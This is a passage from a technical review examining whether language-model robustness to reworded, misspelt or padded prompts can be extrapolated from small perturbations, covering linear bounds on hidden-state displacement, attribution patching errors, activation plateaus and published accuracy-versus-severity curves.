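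They also compared types of edit, making up to three per prompt. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by light paraphrases, in which a language model replaced only one to three words. Romanou and colleagues found the same order in accuracy, which fell more with word-level noise than with paraphrases.

Another comparison is harder to use because Liu and Chu report opposite results. In the main text, they report that adding or reordering text in a template moved the hidden state further than replacing one word with a synonym. In the appendix, they report the opposite "in all cases". They describe both results as consistent with their conclusions.

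Within each model family, the bound was positively correlated with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often two templates get different grades on the same item. This is some evidence that the bound tracks a real property of models, but it is limited because each family contained only two or three models, which also differed in size and accuracy. Liu and Chu averaged the bound over all layers for this comparison. If the bound were valid at every layer, the lowest value would be the best available limit, even if later layers had high values.

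In a final experiment, they forced the displacement to zero by running the model on one prompt, replacing its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and letting the model continue. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer with that from an ordinary run on the equivalent prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the average difference without the replacement was 2.49, or a factor of about 12 in probability.

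| Depth of the replacement | Average difference in log probability | Equivalent factor in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12 |
| One quarter of the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Half | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Liu and Chu read this as proof that displacement causes the sensitivity. The replacement does have an effect, but it would reduce the difference in almost any network. Replacing the last token's final hidden state would make the two outputs identical, since the model calculates the next token from that state. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the output changes in proportion to the displacement. To test that, they could have moved the hidden state a quarter or half of the way and checked whether the output moved by the same fraction.

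When Liu and Chu replaced the hidden state, the displacement was zero and so was the bound, but the outputs still differed by a factor of 2 to 5. If the replaced state had contained everything the later layers use, the two runs would have been identical from that point on. They probably differed because Liu and Chu replaced only the last token's vector, while later layers still used the vectors of the other tokens. If so, the bound omits part of the change in the prompt as well as the remainder.

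### Log probabilities and answers

A large change in the log probability of the correct letter doesn't necessarily change the answer. Suppose a new template makes the model likely to begin its reply with "The", and the probabilities of A, B, C and D all fall to a tenth of their previous values. The log probability of the correct letter falls by 2.3, but the ranking of the four letters stays the same, so an evaluator who takes the most probable letter gets the same answer as before.

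Liu and Chu acknowledge that they consider only one token at a time. When they repeated the analysis with a random digit as $y$ instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher but the measured differences were much lower, so the bound ranked the two kinds of token in the wrong order. They attribute the low differences to the low probabilities of digits, but this doesn't explain much on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.1.

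### Whether the remainder is negligible

Liu and Chu drop the remainder for two reasons. The first is their claim that it vanishes "faster than" the squared displacement as the prompts get closer. The standard result is weaker. If a function has bounded curvature, the remainder is at most a constant times the squared displacement, so it vanishes faster than the displacement but not necessarily faster than its square. For example, the linear approximation to $x^2$ at zero is 0, so the remainder is $x^2$, which is exactly the squared displacement.

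Either statement describes what happens as the displacement approaches zero. Neither gives the size of the remainder at a displacement of 70.

Their second reason is that prompts with the same meaning are close together in semantic space. But the linear approximation requires the prompts' hidden states to be close, and the paper's main finding is that models push these hidden states apart. If the displacement is large enough to explain prompt sensitivity, it may also be too large for the approximation that connects it to the output. Liu and Chu say in their limitations that the approximation "may introduce some errors" and suggest adding second-order terms.

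To correct the bound, suppose that the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of displacement along the straight line from $h_0$ to $h_1$. This makes $M$ a Lipschitz constant for the gradient instead of the output. After a distance $s$, the slope can differ from the baseline slope by at most $Ms$. Adding up these differences from 0 to $\|\Delta h\|$ gives a remainder of at most $\frac{M}{2}\|\Delta h\|^2$, so

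$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \, \|\Delta h\| + \frac{M}{2}\|\Delta h\|^2$$

This holds if $h$ includes everything the rest of the model uses. The table shows the result for a gradient of length 0.02 and $M = 0.01$. Both numbers are invented, because Liu and Chu don't estimate $M$.

| Displacement | Linear term | Largest possible remainder | Remainder ÷ linear term |
|---|---|---|---|
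| 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 1.40 | 24.5 | 17.5 |

The linear and remainder terms are equal at a displacement of 4, which is twice the gradient's length divided by $M$. At 70, the linear term alone would limit the change in probability to a factor of about 4, but the full bound of 25.9 allows a factor of more than 100 billion. The real change could still be small, since the remainder term is a worst case. With a much smaller $M$, the linear term could dominate even at 70. We therefore can't tell whether the approximation is good from the displacement alone, or from the fact that the prompts mean the same thing.

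An evaluator with only accuracy figures might try to estimate the curvature from the accuracy at the baseline, at half the tested radius and at the full radius $r$. Let $D$ be the accuracy at $r$, minus twice the accuracy at $r/2$, plus the baseline accuracy. If the three points lie on a straight line, $D$ is zero. At a distance of $10r$, a parabola through the three points differs from the straight line through the baseline and $r$ by $180D$, so an error of one percentage point in $D$ would move the parabola's prediction by 180 points. The straight line is less sensitive to error, but a one-point error in the measured accuracy loss at $r$ still becomes a ten-point error at $10r$.

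### Gradient estimates checked against real interventions

Interpretability researchers use the same linear approximation to estimate how each component of a language model affects its result. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's output with its output on a second prompt, and measure how the result changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between each component's two outputs by the gradient. Researchers can measure the approximation's error by comparing these estimates with the activation patching results.

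*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this error for 14 model-task pairs, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. The prompt changes were name swaps or single-token replacements. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the difference between the smallest and largest effects.

The error depended heavily on what they replaced. For the outputs of single attention heads, the median error was between 4% and 7%. For the residual stream, which corresponds to the hidden states in Liu and Chu's analysis, it was 42% in GPT-2 Small and 45% in Pythia-410M. Both models belong to families that Liu and Chu used, and the changes to the prompts were small, so these larger errors are a good reason to doubt that Liu and Chu could ignore the remainder.

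Zhang and Wang split the error into two parts:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the displacement and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The first part grows with the square of the displacement, as in the standard result, and $\Phi$ grows with its cube. Adding the first part to the estimate reduced the median error for the residual stream to about 14% in both models. Most of the curvature came from the layers after the replaced component, so an evaluator can't judge the approximation from that component alone.

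Adding higher-order terms doesn't always make the approximation more accurate. For Pythia-410M on a task with swapped names, the second-order correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang describe the displacement in this case as too large for the expansion. They reduced the error to 18% by dividing the path into five steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one. Those calculations require information from along the path, which an evaluator who has tested only small changes doesn't have.

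Taking five corrected steps didn't always help much. On factual questions with Pythia-410M, they lowered the error only from 69% with the plain gradient to 64%. Averaging the gradient over ten points along the path also left an error of 64%, although this method should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows. Either ten points were too few for a very uneven path, or part of the measured error had another cause.

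Zhang and Wang also used three points on each path to estimate how quickly the curvature changes, and from this calculated a limit on the error that should remain after the second-order correction. The actual error exceeded this limit in 18% of cases for GPT-2 and 5% for Gemma 2 2B. They note that their estimate is only a lower bound on the true constant. An evaluator who estimated $M$ from a few points would also get only a lower bound, as happens when estimating a Lipschitz constant by testing variants.

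Their reliability score compares the second-order term with the linear estimate, much like the last column of the invented table. Flagging every component of Pythia-410M with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the score is useful for deciding which estimates to check but can't replace checking them.

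### Why the errors are hard to predict

The linear estimate can be too high or too low. In an early test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), it overstated effects by a factor of about two on average and explained only 27% of their variation. In the case examined most closely, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope was too steep for the rest of the path.

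The opposite happened in a robot-control model called π0.5, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared with a second model of the same kind. For most types of change to the robot's instructions, the gradient increasingly understated the effects in later layers. For changes of direction, it predicted a large positive effect where the measured effect was negative. Overall, the estimated and measured effects in π0.5 had a correlation of only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The paper warns against assuming that results from one architecture apply to another.

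Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found a similar failure in GPT-2 Large. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the correlation between gradient estimates and true effects was 0.006 over 100 pairs of prompts with swapped names. The correlation rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradient with coefficients computed by treating some nonlinear quantities, such as attention weights, as constants.

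The improved estimate still multiplies each displacement by a fixed set of coefficients, so the effects were regular enough for a linear formula, but the gradient at the original prompt gave the wrong coefficients. This suggests that the effects of prompt changes can be predicted, though not reliably from very small changes. A correlation shows only whether the pattern of effects is right, so the estimated sizes could still be wrong.

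Removing an obvious source of curvature, such as the normalisation layers, doesn't necessarily make a linear approximation more accurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the original GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without these layers. Gradient estimates for the residual stream were no more accurate in the retrained version.

The researchers in these experiments replaced one component at a time, whereas rewording a prompt for a robustness check changes all of them together and lets their effects interact. Most of the changes in the experiments, such as swapped names, also altered the correct answer, which a paraphrase should preserve. The percentages therefore don't carry over directly to paraphrases, and none of these papers gives a distance within which the linear approximation is reliable for language models in general.

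### Straight lines fitted to changed prompts

An evaluator can also fit a linear model to results from changed prompts. LIME, a widely used method for explaining a model's output, hides random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per word. The result is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original near one input. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists several weaknesses, including surrogates that don't match the original model and explanations that vary from one run to the next.

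A linear surrogate assumes that the effects of separate changes add up. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives a counterexample from a film review: "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores because hiding either one makes the sentence sound negative, but they are positive only in combination.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a positive classification is 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.10 without "never" and 0.30 without "fails". Subtracting both losses from 0.95 predicts a probability of −0.55 when both words are missing, which is impossible. The true value might be 0.85, since the remaining words contain nothing negative. Adding up individual effects can also give the wrong answer for typing mistakes. The model may recover one misspelt word from its neighbours, but not if they are misspelt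 too, so twenty mistakes can have more than twenty times the effect of one.

Kang and colleagues built surrogates that include combinations of words and compared them with purely additive ones on film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. They tested each surrogate on 10,000 random masks per input. If every mask is equally likely, about half of the input is hidden each time, so this tests large changes. On long inputs, the surrogates with combinations reproduced the model's output up to 20% better than the additive ones. The models, a version of BERT and Llama 3.2 3B, were small.

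The fitted line also depends on the kind of change made to the prompt. *LIME-LLM* (2026) points out that hiding single words often destroys the meaning a surrogate is supposed to capture, for instance in toxicity detection, so it has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. A surrogate fitted to broken sentences may predict outputs well for other broken sentences but poorly for paraphrases.

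### Correcting the line with a few measurements

Errors in the linear approximation can be systematic, and therefore partly correctable. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components on the same prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. Averaging over more prompts therefore doesn't remove the error. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

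For a single prompt, one method measures the true effects of a small, representative sample of components and adds the median error in that sample to the estimates for the rest. It uses the remaining measurements to check the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many prompts on factual questions, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%.

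An evaluator could try something similar by running a small sample of heavily changed prompts and measuring the linear approximation's error on them. However, Zhang and colleagues found their patterns across components inside a model, and none of these experiments tested whether errors at large perturbation sizes are equally regular across prompts. The correction also requires some results at the target radius $R$, so the evaluator would no longer be predicting from small changes alone.

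## Flat regions and sharp boundaries inside the model

Since 2024, several experiments have found a pattern inside language models that a linear approximation fits especially poorly. When researchers gradually moved a hidden state away from its original position, the output often barely changed, then changed rapidly over a short distance, then barely changed again. They call the flat stretches activation plateaus ("activations" are the numbers in a hidden state). A stable region is the set of hidden states that a plateau crosses.

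### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped these regions by mixing the hidden states of two prompts, A and B:

1. They ran a model on each prompt and recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer, $h_A$ or $h_B$.
2. They calculated 50 evenly spaced mixtures, $h(\alpha) = h_A + \alpha(h_B - h_A)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1.
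3. They ran the model on prompt A again, replaced $h_A$ with $h(\alpha)$, and let the remaining layers continue.
4. They measured how far the last token's final hidden state had moved from its position in the ordinary run on A. They divided this distance by its value at $\alpha = 1$, so every curve runs from 0 to 1.

The model calculates its next-token probabilities from that final hidden state. In one example, prompt A was "The house at the end of the street was very", and prompt B replaced "very" with "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the curve was flat near both ends with a sharp jump between them. The model's preference between the two prompts' most likely next words ("quiet" and "a") changed in much the same way. For two other prompts, which described a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was nearly straight.

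Janiak and colleagues then tested five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. The jump was sharper in the larger models. Untrained OLMo models had nearly straight curves, and a jump emerged and sharpened as training went on. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families but not in Gemma.

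### How layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the jump through GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary between them steeper. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the feed-forward layers constant along the path, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

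Many layers that each have a mild effect can together produce a sharp boundary. Suppose that each layer moves a point at position $\alpha$ between two prompts to $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$, a mild S-shaped curve. Over five layers, a point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. By symmetry, a point that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.97, so the distance between the two points grows from 0.2 to 0.94. Points that start at 0.1 and 0.2 both end very close to 0.

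Not every path has a plateau. Shinkle and Heimersheim also show a pair of prompts in GPT-2 Large with a fairly straight curve.

Plateaus seem to surround the hidden states that a model actually produces. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) first reported the effect in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*. They rotated hidden states of GPT-2 Small in random directions, and the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial hidden state, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities began to change immediately. They warn that there may be a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on inputs unlike its training data. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) similarly reports that natural hidden states lie in basins separated by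 zones that push neighbouring states apart, while artificial ones generally share a basin.

### The distance depends on the direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models react sooner to movement in some directions than in others, as one theory of how models store concepts predicts. According to this theory, when a model represents more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, the concepts interfere slightly with each other. The model has to suppress this interference without suppressing the concepts themselves. It should therefore be more sensitive to movement along a single concept's direction than along a mixture of several.

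They rotated a hidden state $h$ by an angle $\theta$ towards a direction $v$:

$$h(\theta) = \cos\theta\; h + \sin\theta\; \|h\|\, v$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $h$. The rotation keeps the length of $h$ constant, so any effect comes only from the change in its direction. They usually rotated the last token's hidden state at layer 2 and measured how far the hidden state at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they took the largest movement each direction caused and set the threshold at half the smaller value.

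To find a direction for a concept such as gender, they averaged the differences between hidden states for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then measured where mixtures of two directions broke the plateau and fitted the curve

$$|u|^p + |w|^p = 1$$

where $u$ and $w$ are the movements along the two directions, each divided by the movement that breaks the plateau in that direction alone. With $p = 2$, the curve is a circle and mixtures get no special treatment. If $p$ is above 2, a mixture has to go further before the plateau breaks.

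In Gemma 2 9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for pairs of concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. This model does have plateaus, although Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as an exception. For concept directions, $p$ was also above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect is small. When $p$ is 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single direction ($2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as far).

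The differences between individual directions matter more to an evaluator. On a measure based on next-token probabilities, the most responsive directions had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones. A boundary's distance in one direction is therefore a poor guide to its distance in another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect some learned robustness unrelated to error correction, but this problem remains under either explanation.

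### Why a flat start does not locate the boundary

A hypothetical model has an accuracy of 0.95 up to some boundary in perturbation size and 0.20 beyond it. An evaluator tests sizes up to $r = 1$. The table compares a boundary at size 2 with one at size 20.

| Perturbation size | Accuracy, boundary at 2 | Accuracy, boundary at 20 | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
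| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Both models have a slope of zero at the baseline prompt and the same accuracy everywhere within the tested radius $r$, so they get the same robustness score, although one fails at $2r$ and the other at $20r$.

Real boundaries are smoother than this, so some trace of a nearby boundary might reach the tested prompts. How much depends on the sharpness of the boundary. Take the curve

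$$g(s) = 0.20 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{k(s-b)}}$$

where $s$ is the perturbation size, $b$ is the position of the boundary and $k$ is its sharpness. With $b = 2$ and $k = 2$, accuracy falls by about 8 percentage points between sizes 0 and 1, and an evaluator would probably notice. With $k = 10$, it falls by 0.003 points, and distinguishing that loss from chance would take more than 300 million runs at each size.

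A sharper boundary thus improves the local score and removes the warning. If the trend Janiak and colleagues found carries over to evaluations, larger and longer-trained models could get better robustness scores without their boundaries being any further away.

A score based on probabilities can detect a model that is getting closer to another answer, but even this kind of score may change little until the boundary is close. In the examples from Janiak and colleagues, the model's preference between the two next words changed little at first and then sharply, as the hidden state did.

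Measured plateaus have a slight slope. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that the output of GPT-2 Small changes nearly linearly before the jump, at a rate that varies. A steeper start doesn't necessarily mean a closer boundary. They compared paths towards real hidden states with paths towards artificial ones, built from directions that a second network had learned to pick out. Their results suggest that the output changed faster at the start of one set of artificial paths than on the real paths, yet the jump came later on average, 57% of the way along instead of 52%.

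Measuring the slope with smaller steps doesn't help either, because rounding errors eventually dominate the result. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B by extremely small amounts, in some tests around $10^{-10}$. Most steps had no effect, and a few caused sudden jumps. In one case, the estimated slope was above 900, although the steepest true slope was about 615. Averaging 100 noisy runs brought the estimate down to about 600. The tiny plateaus where steps had no effect come from the computer's limited precision and have no known connection with stable regions.

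### What would locate it

To find the boundary, an evaluator must first know a point beyond it, where the output has changed, so small perturbations alone aren't enough. If a path crosses only one boundary, the quickest method is to test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends give different results, and repeat. Ten tests narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the path. This method can miss a boundary if the path leaves a region and comes back.

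A less demanding approach is to look for the point where the straight line begins to bend. On 1,000 paths between real hidden states in GPT-2 Small, Giglemiani and colleagues found that, on average, the slope first differed from its initial value by more than 10% about 30% of the way along. The steepest point was usually between 30% and 70% of the way along. A test that went a third of the way to another prompt would therefore often have detected the change in slope, while one that stopped at a tenth would usually have missed it. These percentages come from one small model and unrelated prompts, and they varied a lot from path to path. An evaluator would have to measure many paths in the model under test to learn how far away its boundaries usually are.

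### From hidden states to reworded prompts

Stable regions could also support some extrapolation. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions group prompts by meaning. If so, most paraphrases would stay in the original prompt's region and barely change the model's answer, and even a complete rewrite would have little effect if it kept the meaning. This would help explain why paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5 in the tests by Romanou and colleagues.

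The evidence for this reading is thin. It comes partly from three pairs of prompts that Janiak and colleagues considered similar and three they considered dissimilar. One of the dissimilar pairs differs only in whether someone picks up the phone to call "her" or "him", a small difference in meaning that still changes the most likely next token. The nearly straight curves for similar prompts are also ambiguous. Every curve ends at 1 by construction, so we can't tell from its shape whether the total change in output was small.

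In a larger comparison, the pairs with the straightest curves consistently shared their last token, unlike the pairs with the sharpest jumps. Janiak and colleagues count this as support for a link with meaning, but many of the pairs with straight curves were unrelated in content. In one pair, the first passage ended in "And when the" and the second in "how much I am in the". After a single layer, the last token's hidden state probably still depends mostly on that token, so the two starting points may simply have been close together. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller. Janiak and colleagues suspect this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, these models would have boundaries between prompts that a smaller model treats alike.

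A jump halfway between two prompts may also never occur in practice, because the points between them need not correspond to any text. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the input embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in several open models. When asked whether the mixture was red, Llama 3 moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the mixture shifted from apples to bananas. When asked for the mixture's most common colour, it favoured "green" near the middle, an answer it did not give for either fruit alone.

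Most of these experiments altered only the last token's hidden state, in passages of 5 to 10 tokens, whereas a paraphrase usually changes many earlier tokens and may leave the last one unchanged. Most of the studies also measured either a hidden state or the probabilities of a single next token. A worked solution may need hundreds of tokens, and the model could cross a boundary at any of them.

None of these studies extrapolated an evaluation score, and none shows how to convert a position on such a path into a number of typing errors or a degree of paraphrase. Liu and Chu measured how far rewordings move hidden states but did not locate the boundaries around the same prompts. Measuring both the distances and the boundaries in one model would show whether ordinary rewordings stay well inside a stable region or come close to its edge.

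## How results change as the perturbation grows

Some evaluators strengthen a perturbation in steps and run the model at each one, which gives a curve of accuracy against perturbation strength for each perturbation family. When they publish the result of every step, we can extend a line from the smallest changes and compare it with the measured result at the largest. The published curves have four broad shapes: accuracy stays flat, declines gradually, drops abruptly, or falls and then partly recovers.

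### Measured severity and the collapse point

Golsefid gave four models 4,473 altered versions of 100 arithmetic problems. The alterations fall into seven families, each with five severity levels. Golsefid plots accuracy against measured severity, the level the finished prompt reaches, rather than requested severity, the level named in the instruction to the generator.

Plotting accuracy against the requested severity of a perturbation, rather than the severity it actually reaches, can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time at level 2 and 55% of the time at level 5, but half of the prompts requested at level 5 only reach level 2. Accuracy at level 5 would then appear to be 75%, and the model would look much more robust than it is.

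Golsefid summarises each curve by its collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline:

$$\text{CP} = \min\{k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.80 \times \text{acc}(L_0)\}$$

Here $L_0$ is the unperturbed baseline and $L_k$ is level $k$. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini had a baseline accuracy of 0.893, so its threshold was 0.714. Microsoft's phi4-mini, a small open model, had a baseline of 0.723 and a threshold of 0.578. The table gives the collapse points for the six families in which the original answer stays correct.

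| Perturbation family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant context | none | none | 1 | none |
| Added length | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

A collapse point is easy to compare across models, but it leaves out most of the curve. A model that loses 19% of its accuracy at level 1 and stays there never collapses, while one that loses 21% collapses at once. The collapse of gpt-4o-mini under irrelevant context was probably of this shallow kind. Golsefid also reports a quantity called stability, which is accuracy weighted by perturbation size:

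$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, d_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the grade on test $i$ and $d_i$ is the size of the change in characters. A model that answers correctly after changes of size 0.1 and 0.2 but fails after one of 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.67 and a stability of 0.375. For gpt-4o-mini under irrelevant context, stability was 0.683, only 0.03 below the threshold. The model seems to have lost about a fifth of its accuracy at the first level and little more after that.

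Chance also affects the collapse point. Golsefid's 605 tests with irrelevant context come to about 121 per level if spread evenly. With that many tests, a model whose true accuracy was 75% at every level would fall below 71.4% on at least one of the five levels more than 60% of the time. Small differences between collapse points therefore mean little. A difference between level 1 and no collapse at all is harder to attribute to chance when stability differs in the same direction.

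### A fall at level 5 that is not all due to size

Across all seven families combined, accuracy declined gradually up to level 4 and then fell steeply. From the baseline to level 5, it fell from 0.98 to 0.65 for o4-mini, from 0.94 to 0.46 for gemini-2.5-flash, from 0.89 to 0.41 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.72 to 0.41 for phi4-mini. The questions themselves are different at level 5, so the steep drop may not be evidence of a boundary that did not show up under milder perturbations.

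The seventh family consists of unanswerable questions, and its five levels are different kinds of question rather than increasing strengths. Level 1 omits essential information, level 2 cites made-up evidence, level 3 asks for a value that nobody can know yet, level 4 refers to something that doesn't exist, and level 5 rests on an impossible premise. The correct response is always to decline or point out the problem. The three commercial models did this for 92% to 95% of the questions with missing information but for only 7% to 8% of those with impossible premises. When they didn't, they usually worked through the arithmetic and returned a number.

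If a fifth of the level 5 tests had impossible premises, those tests alone would lower o4-mini's average by 0.18. They would have to make up about 37% of the tests to explain its whole fall of 0.33. Impossible premises can't explain phi4-mini's fall, because it scored 0.47 on them, above its overall 0.41 at level 5. It must have averaged below 0.41 on the remaining tests, probably because of typing noise and conflicting instructions.

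The mix of the other families can also shift from level to level. Golsefid sorts prompts by measured severity, so if the generator rarely achieved strong changes in a family, that family contributes few prompts to level 5. An evaluator therefore has to look at one family at a time to see the effect of perturbation size.

### Flat curves

In Golsefid's study, paraphrasing was the clearest case of results staying flat as the perturbation grew, with stability within 0.04 of the baseline accuracy for all four models. The automatic checks may have flattened the curve somewhat, because the test included only paraphrases that language models judged to keep the original meaning. A heavy rewrite that causes errors in the tested model may also cause errors in the checking models, which would then reject it.

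In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant sentences into problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They inserted one, two, three, $N$ or $2N$ sentences, where $N$ is the number in the original problem. In one version of the test, the inserted sentences contained no numbers and came from a list of 20 facts about subjects such as history, physics and daily life.

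These sentences barely affected the strongest models. OpenAI's o3 went from 97.4% without them to 97.0% with one sentence and 96.7% with $2N$ sentences. Extrapolating a flat curve from the first step would have been right.

The same assumption would have failed for Qwen2-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy was 82.1% with zero or one inserted sentence, but 75.4% with $2N$. A line through the first two points is flat, so it predicts no loss at any size. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 0.08 points with one sentence and 3.9 points with $2N$.

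Results with one inserted sentence barely predicted which models would decline when more were added. If Sun and colleagues used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, a difference of 0.08 points is one problem. They sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, so two runs on identical prompts could easily differ by more than that. Extrapolating linearly from one sentence to eight would turn half a point of chance variation into four points.

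More tests at the same perturbation size would reduce chance variation, but they wouldn't show how far the flat part of the curve extends. The same is true of the stable regions of hidden states. An evaluator who sees a flat start can reasonably conclude only that the model tolerates the sizes tested.

### Gradual curves

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured small, steady losses on seven kinds of French task. They omitted apostrophes, removed accents or added typing errors at two intensities, with the higher intensity keeping every edit from the lower one. The accent and typing edits each changed about 5% of the words at the lower intensity and 10% at the higher, and the apostrophe edits changed about 2.5% and 5%.

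The study tested six open models on 3,360 questions. At the higher intensity, accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points below the original. The study also calculated the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the candidate answers are from the correct answer, so lower is better. The perturbation roughly doubles from the lower intensity to the higher, so linear extrapolation predicts about twice the change. The table compares this prediction with the measured results.

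| Model | Accuracy predicted (%) | Accuracy measured (%) | Brier score predicted | Brier score measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.40 | 72.17 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.63 | 77.08 | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.31 | 79.97 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.93 | 61.07 | 0.609 | 0.608 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.50 | 74.70 | 0.404 | 0.407 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.48 | 78.04 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

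The predicted accuracies are within a point of the measured ones, but the accuracy losses are themselves only about a point. For Gemma-3-12B, the line predicted a loss of 0.36 points, but the measured loss was 1.16, more than three times as large. None of the accuracy losses at the lower intensity was statistically significant, so the slope of the line came mostly from noise.

The line predicts the Brier score much better, with an error of at most 0.001 for four of the six models. This gives some support to extrapolating from probabilities instead of from right-or-wrong grades. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, removing a few accents changed the probability of the right answer without changing the model's choice. Removing one more accent made the model choose a wrong answer. The test only doubles the perturbation, though, so it is weak evidence about a prompt in which half of the words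 are misspelt.

In the second version of their test, Sun and colleagues moved further from the baseline by inserting sentences that contained numbers and came from other GSM8K problems. With $2N$ of these sentences, the accuracy of Google's gemma-2-2b-it fell from 63.5% to 12.0%. This drop of 51.55 percentage points, or 81% of the model's original accuracy, was the largest in the study.

To compare small and large sizes, we assume in the table that $2N$ is eight sentences, because the paper gives no average and its printed example has four. We make two predictions by extending a straight line, one through the results for the original problem and one inserted sentence, and the other through the results for one and three inserted sentences.

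| Model | Original (%) | One sentence (%) | Predicted from original and one (%) | Predicted from one and three (%) | Measured at $2N$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 94 | 81 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94 | 84 | 17 | 62 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89 | 77 | below 0 | 38 | 57 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 81 | 71 | 2 | 45 | 32 |

The line from the original problem overstates the loss for all 13 models in the study, and would do so for any average length of three sentences or more. The first distracting sentence lowers the score more than later ones do, so the baseline lies off the line that connects the perturbed results. The first sentence probably has a larger effect because it turns a problem in which every number matters into one in which some don't, while later sentences only add more irrelevant numbers.

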